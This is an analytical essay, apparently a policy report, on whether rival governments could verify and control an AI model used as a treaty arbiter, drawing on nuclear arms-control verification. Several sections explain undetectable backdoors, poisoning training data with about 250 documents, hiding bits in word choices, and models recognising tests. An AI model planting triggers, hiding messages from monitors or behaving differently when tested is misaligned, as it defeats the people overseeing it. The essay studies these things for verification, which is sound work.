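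The Trilateral Initiative's experts had more trouble deciding who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, Mayhew explains, the United States and Russia would examine it using methods they kept secret. If they approved it, the agency would have to make sure they hadn't tampered with it. If they rejected it, they might not give a reason or even return it. The experts agreed that all three parties should design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could. Mayhew thinks that more time could have resolved the technical disputes and that the main problem was fading political will.

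The AVNG had an open mode, which displayed full readings of unclassified plutonium, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. *AVNG system demonstration* reports that a joint Russian and American audience saw both in June 2009. The open mode was a sensible way to show that the detectors worked, but a hidden switch could make the device measure correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode. Mayhew writes that the demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials, whose job was to prevent leaks. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device for itself.

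#### Norwegian inspectors in Britain

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In December 2010, Norwegians played the inspectors in an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection, according to slides from the UK government (2012).

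*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the host in the exercise would not give the inspectors plans of the building or explain how the container was made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge how well the seals and the detector would work, or whether the host could fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. A better detector would not have helped them, because they lacked information about its surroundings.

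Norway and the United Kingdom also designed an information barrier together and tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. They call the barrier a research tool and say it would be challenging to use in a real inspection. The two countries are military allies, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what rivals would accept.

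### Random choice and old chips

The random selection that Britain agreed to is one of the monitor's better protections. Suppose Arden delivers ten identical detectors, and Belmar picks one at random for the inspection and four others to take home and dismantle. If Arden has rigged two of the ten, it succeeds only if Belmar uses one rigged detector in the inspection and doesn't take the other home. The chance of that is 2/10 × 5/9, or about 11%. Belmar has about a 67% chance of taking home at least one rigged detector.

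This assumes that Belmar's laboratory can recognise a rigged detector. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn that someone can alter hardware even below the level of a single transistor, and propose a sensor that doesn't depend on trusted electronics. Belmar also has to make its choice early because, according to Tolk, nobody can take a sample once the equipment has measured a sensitive item.

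In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier. Their prototype barrier runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. A manufacturer at that time could hardly have planned a hidden switch to defeat treaty software written decades later. The processor also has only about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit.

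The prototype compares the gamma rays from an item with a stored record of a genuine one. In 150 measurements of each, it clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, and each measurement took two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser used laboratory sources, not warheads, so they showed that the old processor, the 6502, is powerful enough but not that two governments would trust it. A stored record of a real warhead would be secret. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could pass off a new, rigged chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser left proving a chip's age or design for later work.

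### What goes into a model

To trace an AI model's provenance, a rival would have to follow many more ingredients than a detector has:

| Ingredient | Who could influence it | What a rival would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects, including strangers on the web | Where each document came from and who could have changed it |
| Human feedback | People who write or rate answers, often outside contractors | Who they were and what instructions they followed |
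| Code and random numbers | The developer's engineers | Which programs ran in training, and who chose the random starting values |
| Chips | Designers, factories and data-centre owners | Who made them and who has been alone with them |
| Later updates | Whoever runs the system | What has changed since the parties last tested it |

Brotz suggests checking equipment at each stage of its development against the last stage that both sides trust. For example, engineers compare a circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, then the finished circuit with the diagram. This works for copies of a model, because engineers can check whether two files of weights match exactly. It doesn't work for training, because nobody can read through billions of weights and confirm that they do what the treaty requires and nothing more. Random selection doesn't help either, because all copies of a model are identical.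 If the developer rigged the original, Belmar learns no more from taking apart several copies than from taking apart one.

Kütt and Glaser's idea is also hard to transfer to AI models, because the argument for the 6502 depends partly on the chip's simplicity and on nobody having foreseen its use in inspections. Arden and Belmar could choose a model whose weights were public years before the explosion at the customs post, so that its developer could not have rigged it for that case. But a developer today can easily foresee that governments might consult its model, and could plant a backdoor that works in any dispute.

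### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can give some models a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows it how to change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model and finds it as accurate as one without a backdoor.

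The weaker form of the proof applies to any classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". It shows that a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers could not feasibly find even one application on which the rigged model differs from the honest one. In the stronger form, the bank also has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers, yet no efficient test can tell its model from an honest one.

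Both forms assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a practical amount of time. The stronger form also covers only a few simple types of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these have a single layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. Modern language models have many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That conclusion is too sweeping for inspectors who have the weights of a large model, but the proof still gives them reason for caution because it shows that full access is not always enough to detect a backdoor.

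Later work extends the proof and offers a partial defence. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models trained by any method, provided the developer then obfuscates them, or scrambles them so that they still work but nobody can follow how. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls the necessary form of obfuscation impractical. Two governments could also refuse to use a scrambled model.

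The defence removes backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their example is an adding program that gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose you want 214 + 350 but suspect that someone has rigged that sum. You pick a random number, say 61, and have the program work out 214 + 61 = 275, 350 − 61 = 289 and 275 + 289 = 564, so you never ask for the suspect sum directly. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, and if you repeat the process with other random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

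The defence works only where the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a nearly straight-line relationship. It might protect an arbiter that calculates the force of a blast from sensor readings, but it offers no obvious help in deciding whether a mortar is a heavy weapon, because nobody can split that question into random pieces and add up the answers.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

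An honest developer can also produce a rigged model if someone else has tampered with the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much tampering this takes. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

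Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and otherwise wrote normally. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

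The researchers also poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Developers often get the data for this stage from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

Both parties would notice if an arbiter suddenly produced gibberish, so Arden would want a trigger that made the model favour its account of the explosion in normal prose. These experiments didn't test whether 250 documents could do that. The models were also small by current standards, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

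Even so, the result makes it much harder to check a model's data by sampling. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models would have trained on about 155 million of them. Inspectors could use the formula the IAEA uses to decide how many canisters to open. They would have to read about 1.4 million documents for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, and they would still have to recognise it. Software could search for gibberish, but a document with a subtle purpose might look like any other web page.

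### Models under national law

Governments also shape models openly. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Developers that don't offer their services to the public in mainland China are exempt.

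The United States has a narrower rule. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be excluded. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to other customers, although a company may prefer to train one model for everybody.

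The Chinese rules are broader, because they apply to services for the general public and cover political content directly. But each government has claimed some power over what a model may present as true or acceptable, and a rival state can object to that power without evidence of tampering. If Arden's law banned model outputs that cast doubt on its claim to an island, Belmar would reject an Arden-built arbiter in a dispute over the island without testing whether the law had changed the model's answers. Exempting arbiters from the law might not reassure Belmar, since the developer would probably start from a model it had already trained for the Arden market.

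Published laws are still easier to deal with than backdoors, because Belmar can read Arden's law and insist that the arbiter's mandate exclude the topics the law affects.

### Would a jointly built model solve the problem?

If neither government trusts a model the other built, they could build one together, as the Trilateral Initiative's experts planned to do with their detector. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that joint design can help both sides trust equipment if they first agree on a thorough specification.

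If Arden and Belmar built the system jointly, they could generate the random numbers together. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that several servers could do this, provided at least one was honest. Arden and Belmar could each seal a random number in an envelope, then open both and add the numbers. Neither could steer the total, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number. This would block the stronger form of the backdoor, but only if both sides had agreed on the training method and could verify that the developer had followed it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving this takes much more work than the training itself. They also expect the problem to be much harder when the developer supplies expertise as well as computers, as it would for a modern language model.

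The training data are a bigger problem. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that cooperation could let one side place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. If Arden and Belmar each supplied half the documents, either could easily slip in 250 poisoned ones. Giving both sides a veto over every document would remove openly slanted text, but not poisoned documents that the other side failed to recognise.

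States also could not count on two backdoors to cancel out, as the votes of two loyal judges often do at the International Court of Justice. Each judge has only one vote, but a government can trigger its backdoor whenever it likes, so the finding might depend on who submitted the last document.

The stronger side may also refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a state with a lead in AI may fear that joint work will help its rival catch up. They think research into ways of verifying AI may suit rivals better. If so, Arden and Belmar might find it easier to work together on the tests than on the model.

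If governments did build a model, they would still have to decide where to run it, since whoever had sole control of the computers could alter it. Each government could run its own copy on chips it trusted and compare the answers. A difference would suggest that someone had changed one of the copies, but a backdoor from the original training would be in every copy, so the comparison would not reveal it.

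## What each side can inspect

The question of who runs an AI arbiter's computers resembles an older problem in nuclear test monitoring. To detect a small explosion in the Soviet Union, an American seismometer had to be on Soviet soil, where the Soviets could tamper with any data it sent. Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on the problem. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons announced a complete technical solution.

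### A signed seismometer

Suppose Belmar installs a seismometer in Arden. If the seismometer sends unencrypted readings, Arden can replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. Belmar can prevent this forgery by encrypting the readings, but then Arden can't tell whether the seismometer is sending something else, such as a spy's report.

An ordinary secret key doesn't solve this, because the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that a host with the key could read the messages but also forge them. Belmar could hand over each key after the message went out, but by then Arden might already have let secrets through.

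A digital signature uses two keys, one for signing and one for checking. Omura, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, describes how a seismometer would use them:

1. A tamper-proof module inside the instrument holds the signing key. Both governments have the checking key.
2. For each block of readings, the module calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the readings.
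3. The module turns the hash into a signature with the signing key. It sends the signature and the readable data to both governments, and perhaps to the United Nations.
4. Each recipient uses the checking key to turn the signature back into a hash, and compares this with a hash calculated from the readings.

A toy example shows why Arden could check a signature but not make one. Suppose the hash is 5. The module raises it to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14, as the signature. Arden raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. This matches the hash, so the signature is genuine. If Arden altered the readings and the hash became 6, the old signature would still give 5. To sign the new readings, Arden would need the secret number 7. Arden could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real systems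 use numbers with hundreds of digits, chosen so that nobody can split them in a practical amount of time.

The two governments can still dispute a record that carries only one signature. If Belmar built the module and kept a copy of the signing key, it could forge a record of an explosion in Arden. Arden could also dismiss a genuine record by claiming that Belmar had forged it. Simmons solved this by chaining together separate authentication systems, one from each participant. Nobody can then forge a record undetected unless all the participants conspire, and each government has to trust only the part it contributed. An outside arbiter can rely on the record without trusting either government.

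Stations in the test-ban network sign their data. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the equipment is kept in locked vaults or buildings with intrusion switches, and the data centre in Vienna doesn't use data whose signatures fail verification to detect events. The centre also compares each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, which could expose a false reading that has a valid signature.

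#### What a signature leaves open

Simmons assumed that the parties already had a working instrument and could cheat only by manipulating its data. A signature proves that the readings came from the instrument, but the instrument may be faulty, or Arden may have muffled the explosion before its tremor reached the instrument. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) therefore treats confidence in the equipment and confidence in the data as separate but related problems.

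A signature can't stop a host from withholding data, as Russia did in 2019, but numbering the messages makes a gap obvious. In a sensor design from Sandia National Laboratories (2019), the sensor numbers its messages and destroys its signing key if it detects tampering.

Signatures can also leak secrets. Some methods allow many valid signatures for the same message, and the module is supposed to choose among them at random. Simmons showed that a rigged module could use the choice as a code, with one signature standing for 0 and another for 1. Either signature would pass Arden's check, and the readings would be as expected. Ten such choices could identify one missile silo among a thousand, because they allow 1,024 combinations. In two of the methods he studied, the hidden message could be as long as the open one. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message prevents this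 leak.

### Access that proves too much

The seismometer's host can safely read all its data because the data contain little that either side wants to hide. Most inspections reveal more of what states want to hide, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitor gains a military advantage.

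They express the first requirement mathematically. For a deal without inspections, and leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the monitor detects it before it succeeds, G is what the cheating state would gain if the programme succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheating state stands to lose if the other side finds out.

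Suppose λ is 10%, G is 100, k is 1 and S is 30. Arden's expected gain from cheating is then 10 − 1 = 9, and the chance of detection must be at least 22% to deter it. If satellites provide only a 10% chance, Arden will cheat, so there is no deal. Inspectors might raise the chance to 40%, but they might also learn where Arden's air defences are weak. If this knowledge made an attack worth more to Belmar than the deal, Belmar would break the deal. Arden can foresee this and refuse the inspectors even if it is not cheating.

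Coe and Vaynman argue that in the years before 2003, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain similarly feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage.

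The theory explains a lot, but it is hard to test from a state's conduct. With a refusal like Iran's since 2025, the state may fear attack or may want to hide weapons work. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off itself makes the domestic quarrels so difficult, because the inspections that would satisfy one side's hawks are too intrusive for the other side.

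In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military and civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) contrasts it with a fermenter, which might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors have to look closely to tell which, and may learn a company's trade secrets in the process.

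Daley places large AI data centres somewhere in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can spot a forbidden project in a data centre's records can also extract other secrets from them. An AI arbiter should be easier to inspect if the parties build it only for arbitration and run it on dedicated computers. If they adapt a company's best commercial model instead, inspecting it could reveal the company's most valuable secrets.

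States decide how much access is enough partly on political grounds. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

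### The Russian camera

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to take pictures, and lets rivals examine one another's equipment. The text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) requires sensors that are commercially available to all members. It limits optical cameras to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, so they can't distinguish objects closer together than that. On the way to or from an observation flight, covers that open only from the outside keep the sensors from working. The observed country receives a copy of all the data, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

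Members inspect each new aircraft and its sensors before it can fly. States that skip an inspection cannot reject its conclusions, under a clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Certification Report Clause in Contracts*. In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 states examined a Russian Tu-214 carrying a digital camera at an airfield near Moscow, TASS reported. Certification required unanimity, and only the American delegation did not sign.

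*U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that members had already approved the same camera in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. A Russian official said the American delegation cited instructions from Washington and gave no reason. A week later, an American under secretary of state told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States announced its approval the next day and formally certified the aircraft on 24 September.

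The delay may have been partly technical. But *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (Air Force Times, 2018) reports an earlier Pentagon worry that digital sensors would give Russia more information than the older American equipment could collect. A camera can meet every limit in the treaty and still give its owner that advantage, so inspecting it couldn't remove the objection. The inspection probably made the refusal harder to sustain, since 22 other delegations had looked at the same aircraft and found nothing wrong.

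Certification did not save the arrangement from other disputes. One had prevented any treaty flights in 2018 by the time Reif wrote. In May 2020 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw over alleged Russian violations, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty on Open Skies*. US complaints included Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad, a dispute that examining a camera could not have resolved.

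### Four checks on an AI arbiter

Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, let an AI model decide which of them fired a mortar. Belmar loses and asks for proof that the process was sound. It might want to know whether the agreed model ran, whether the model received all the evidence, how the developer trained the model, or why the model reached its answer. Each question requires a different tool, and a convincing answer to one may be no help in answering the others.

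#### Did the agreed model run?

Before any dispute, both governments can calculate a hash of the model's weights, which takes very little computing power. If anyone later changes a single weight, the hash will no longer match. The hash should also cover the standing instructions, the filters and the rest of the software.

A matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the computer used that file. With hardware attestation, the chip itself hashes what it has loaded and signs a report. The work takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. Some leading AI chips already offer this under the name confidential computing.

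But the report is only as reliable as the chip. If Arden extracted the chip's signing key, it could sign a false report. If an Arden company made the chip, Belmar might suspect that the company had kept a copy of the key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more optimistic about the technology in general, but also wouldn't rely on current versions to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

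Belmar could instead rerun the case on its own chips, although it could then also test future arguments on its copy. The rerun may give a different answer even if nobody has cheated, because language models usually choose some words at random and different chips round numbers differently. The parties would have to fix the random choices and the method of calculation in advance.

#### Did it receive all the evidence?

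Each government could register hashes of its evidence before the case begins. If all the evidence is open, the other side can check that the model received every registered file. If some of it is secret, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation used the registered files without revealing their contents.

A simple game shows how such proofs work. You have a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to your colour-blind friend. Your friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If you couldn't tell the balls apart, you would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Your friend becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red.

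For an AI model, the proof covers an enormous number of multiplications. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, a calculation that normally takes about a second. Leading models are much larger. Proofs this slow are impractical for a chatbot, but governments can wait longer for a finding. The WTO panel in the clean-energy dispute took 22 months. If the arbiter needed ten minutes of computing to reach a finding and the proof took a thousand times as long, the proof would be ready in about a week.

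Evidence that nobody registers is a harder problem. Cryptography can show that the arbiter used all the evidence it was given, but not that the evidence was complete. If Arden destroys a radar recording before the case begins, the proof will still be valid. Numbered records from a sealed instrument would expose the gap, but witness statements and intelligence reports don't come in a numbered series.

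#### How was it trained?

A developer can save the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code used between saves. Inspectors then rerun some of these stages and check that each produces the next saved version. The last version's hash must match the arbiter's, or the developer could add secret training at the end.

Inspectors can't rely on rerunning a few stages of training. Suppose the developer has falsified 10 of 1,000 stages. By the formula nuclear inspectors use for canisters, inspectors would have to rerun about 206 stages for a 90% chance of including at least one false one. For a large model, repeating a fifth of the training would be very expensive. The inspectors would also need computers that both governments trusted.

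*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of partial rerun as one of several ways to check large AI projects. It lists unsolved problems, such as detecting data and code designed to fool the rerun, and notes that many of the technologies it discusses have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes are ready now, but their effectiveness depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie.

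Baker and colleagues also want to detect secret AI projects elsewhere, which is harder than checking one arbiter. Arden and Belmar need only one model's records. But even perfect records show only that the developer followed the stated procedure. If the agreed data contained 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor, rerunning the training correctly would reproduce it.

#### Why did it decide as it did?

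A language model will explain its answer if asked, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an American AI developer, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

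Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even short prompts took a few hours of human work. The tools have improved since, but as of 2026 they can't fully explain how a large model weighed a long case file. They may reveal something suspicious, such as a strong response to a phrase that should be irrelevant. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, especially since some backdoors may be undetectable.

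Belmar may not need a full account. The losing side in a court case can't inspect the judge's brain, so it reads the judgment and checks whether the evidence and the law support it. Belmar could check the model's written reasons in the same way, whether or not they match the internal calculation. This works well for a claim that Belmar's engineers can check, such as "the crater points north-west", but less well for a choice between two defensible readings of "heavy weapons", because a biased model could write a respectable argument for either.

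### Letting a machine see the secrets

In all four checks, one side may have to show something it wants to hide. Harack reports a way to limit this, which the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They showed that organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, while each kept its own data hidden from the others.

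This two-way secrecy matters because the evaluator may have secrets too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons might contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. Harack says this approach could work at scale today, which seems reasonable for commercial models. The demonstration is weaker evidence about rival states, because its participants wanted it to succeed, while a hostile government might try to break into the hardware.

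For more sensitive secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A government would run its model at home and register hashes of the work as it went. Later it would bring the data to the centre, where computers would check the data against the hashes and run the agreed tests. He expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Code can check a hash or count correct answers, but it can't easily assess whether a model's training favoured one country's view of a border. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate models instead. Arden and Belmar could build such an evaluations bot together, let it examine the arbiter's weights and training data, and receive only its conclusions. Scher and Thiergart say this would be very useful but would depend on favourable developments in AI. The evaluator would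 also raise the same questions as the arbiter about who built it and how anyone could check it. It could be easier to trust than the arbiter if it contained no secrets, since both governments could then examine it completely before it was given anything sensitive.

The same idea could apply to the dispute itself. In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a trusted AI model for private calculations that are too complex for cryptography. The model would receive each party's secrets, give an answer in an agreed form and retain no data from the case. Arden could submit classified radar data and Belmar an intercepted radio message, and both would learn only whether the shell came from Arden's bank.

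The form of the answer matters because free text can carry hidden messages, as signatures can. A report with 50 places where either of two synonyms would fit can hide 50 bits, far more than the ten needed to identify a missile silo. A plain yes or no carries only one bit, although a government might still work out a secret by asking many questions.

But a one-word finding is also the hardest kind to accept. If the finding is yes, Arden loses without seeing the intercepted message and can't argue that Belmar misunderstood it. Governments have made a similar complaint about secret intelligence in nuclear safeguards. An inspector could check that the right model ran on the registered files, but Arden would have no explanation of the finding to examine. The arrangement therefore seems better suited to narrow factual questions, on which a government might accept an instrument's reading without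 an explanation, than to questions about what a treaty means.

### When a test doesn't look like a real case

Since none of these tools fully explains a model, governments would also want to test its behaviour. If it decided 1,000 representative cases without an error, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.3%. That conclusion depends on the model behaving the same way in real disputes.

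Inspection can fail when a system detects that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test, turned the pollution controls fully on, and reduced them on the road. The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

An AI model could behave differently under test without being programmed to, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A good test record is less reassuring when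 a model can recognise tests, even though recognising one doesn't mean the model will behave differently.

Arden and Belmar could make their tests more realistic by using old disputes with the names changed, or by hiding the real case among 99 invented ones in the same format. They would also have to block the arbiter's access to the news, because a search for the ruined customs post would show which of the hundred cases was real.

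## Who can choose, change or switch off an AI arbiter

Inspectors can establish what an AI arbiter is on the day they examine it, but whoever controls the computers it runs on could change it the next day. Governments that have agreed on a model therefore still have to decide who can choose, fund, instruct, update or shut down the arbiter, and who can overrule its findings.

### Six powers

Unless a treaty provided otherwise, the powers would probably fall to these people:

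| Power | Run by a company | Run by one state | Run by a treaty body | Run by two rivals jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Its managers | The government | Member states, by vote or consensus | Both, so either can refuse |
| Funding | Customers and investors | The government | Members, with the richest paying most | Both, so either can stop paying |
| Instructions | Its engineers, within national law | A ministry | Staff, under rules the members approve | Both |
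| Updates | Its engineers | A ministry | Staff propose, members approve | Both |
| Overruling | Its managers, by withdrawing a result | The government | A council or appeal court | Both together |
| Shutdown | The company, its cloud supplier or its home government | The government | The members, or the state that hosts the computers | Either, by cutting off its half |

The power to choose the model is most valuable after a dispute has begun. Suppose five models are good enough to judge the explosion at the customs post, and each has a 40% chance of finding for Arden. If Arden privately tried the case on all five before proposing one, it would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding at least one that favoured it. The real figure would be lower, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. The two governments could avoid the problem by choosing a model before any dispute,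 or by drawing lots among approved models, as the 1907 convention did with umpires.

Developers usually give a model standing instructions that it receives before every request, and these can decide a case. Suppose the arbiter estimates a 70% chance that Arden fired the shell. If the instructions set the threshold for finding a violation at 60%, Arden loses, and if they set it at 80%, Arden wins. Someone who can edit the instructions can therefore change the ruling without a backdoor.

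Arden and Belmar could make it harder to control the arbiter through its funding by depositing ten years' running costs in advance. They would still have to pick a bank, and the bank's home government could freeze the account.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

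The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says many less capable models could find the same flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence services using such models had a factual basis, but calls the legal reasoning novel. The Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to three of its own advisory opinions, and required a licence for every foreign person in the world. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

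American users got access back first. On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models, and that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

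If Arden and Belmar had been using Fable as their arbiter, their case would have stopped in June for reasons unrelated to the explosion. An order that the company could have carried out exactly would have been worse for neutrality, because American lawyers would have kept the model while their foreign opponents lost it.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. An executive order of 2 June had set up a supposedly voluntary review of new models, but by October the government hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models the review covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner adds that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's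 request. Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same over Mythos, and wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. Those safeguards would help American companies more than a foreign government, which would still depend on American courts.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable the AI systems they rely on, or materially modify them without the government's approval. A rival offered an American-run arbiter could reasonably ask for the same protection. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers already call Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the National Security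 Agency, an American intelligence service, to certify AI systems for them.

### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, had already experienced how a supplier's home government can affect access to a service. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. The court had recently issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

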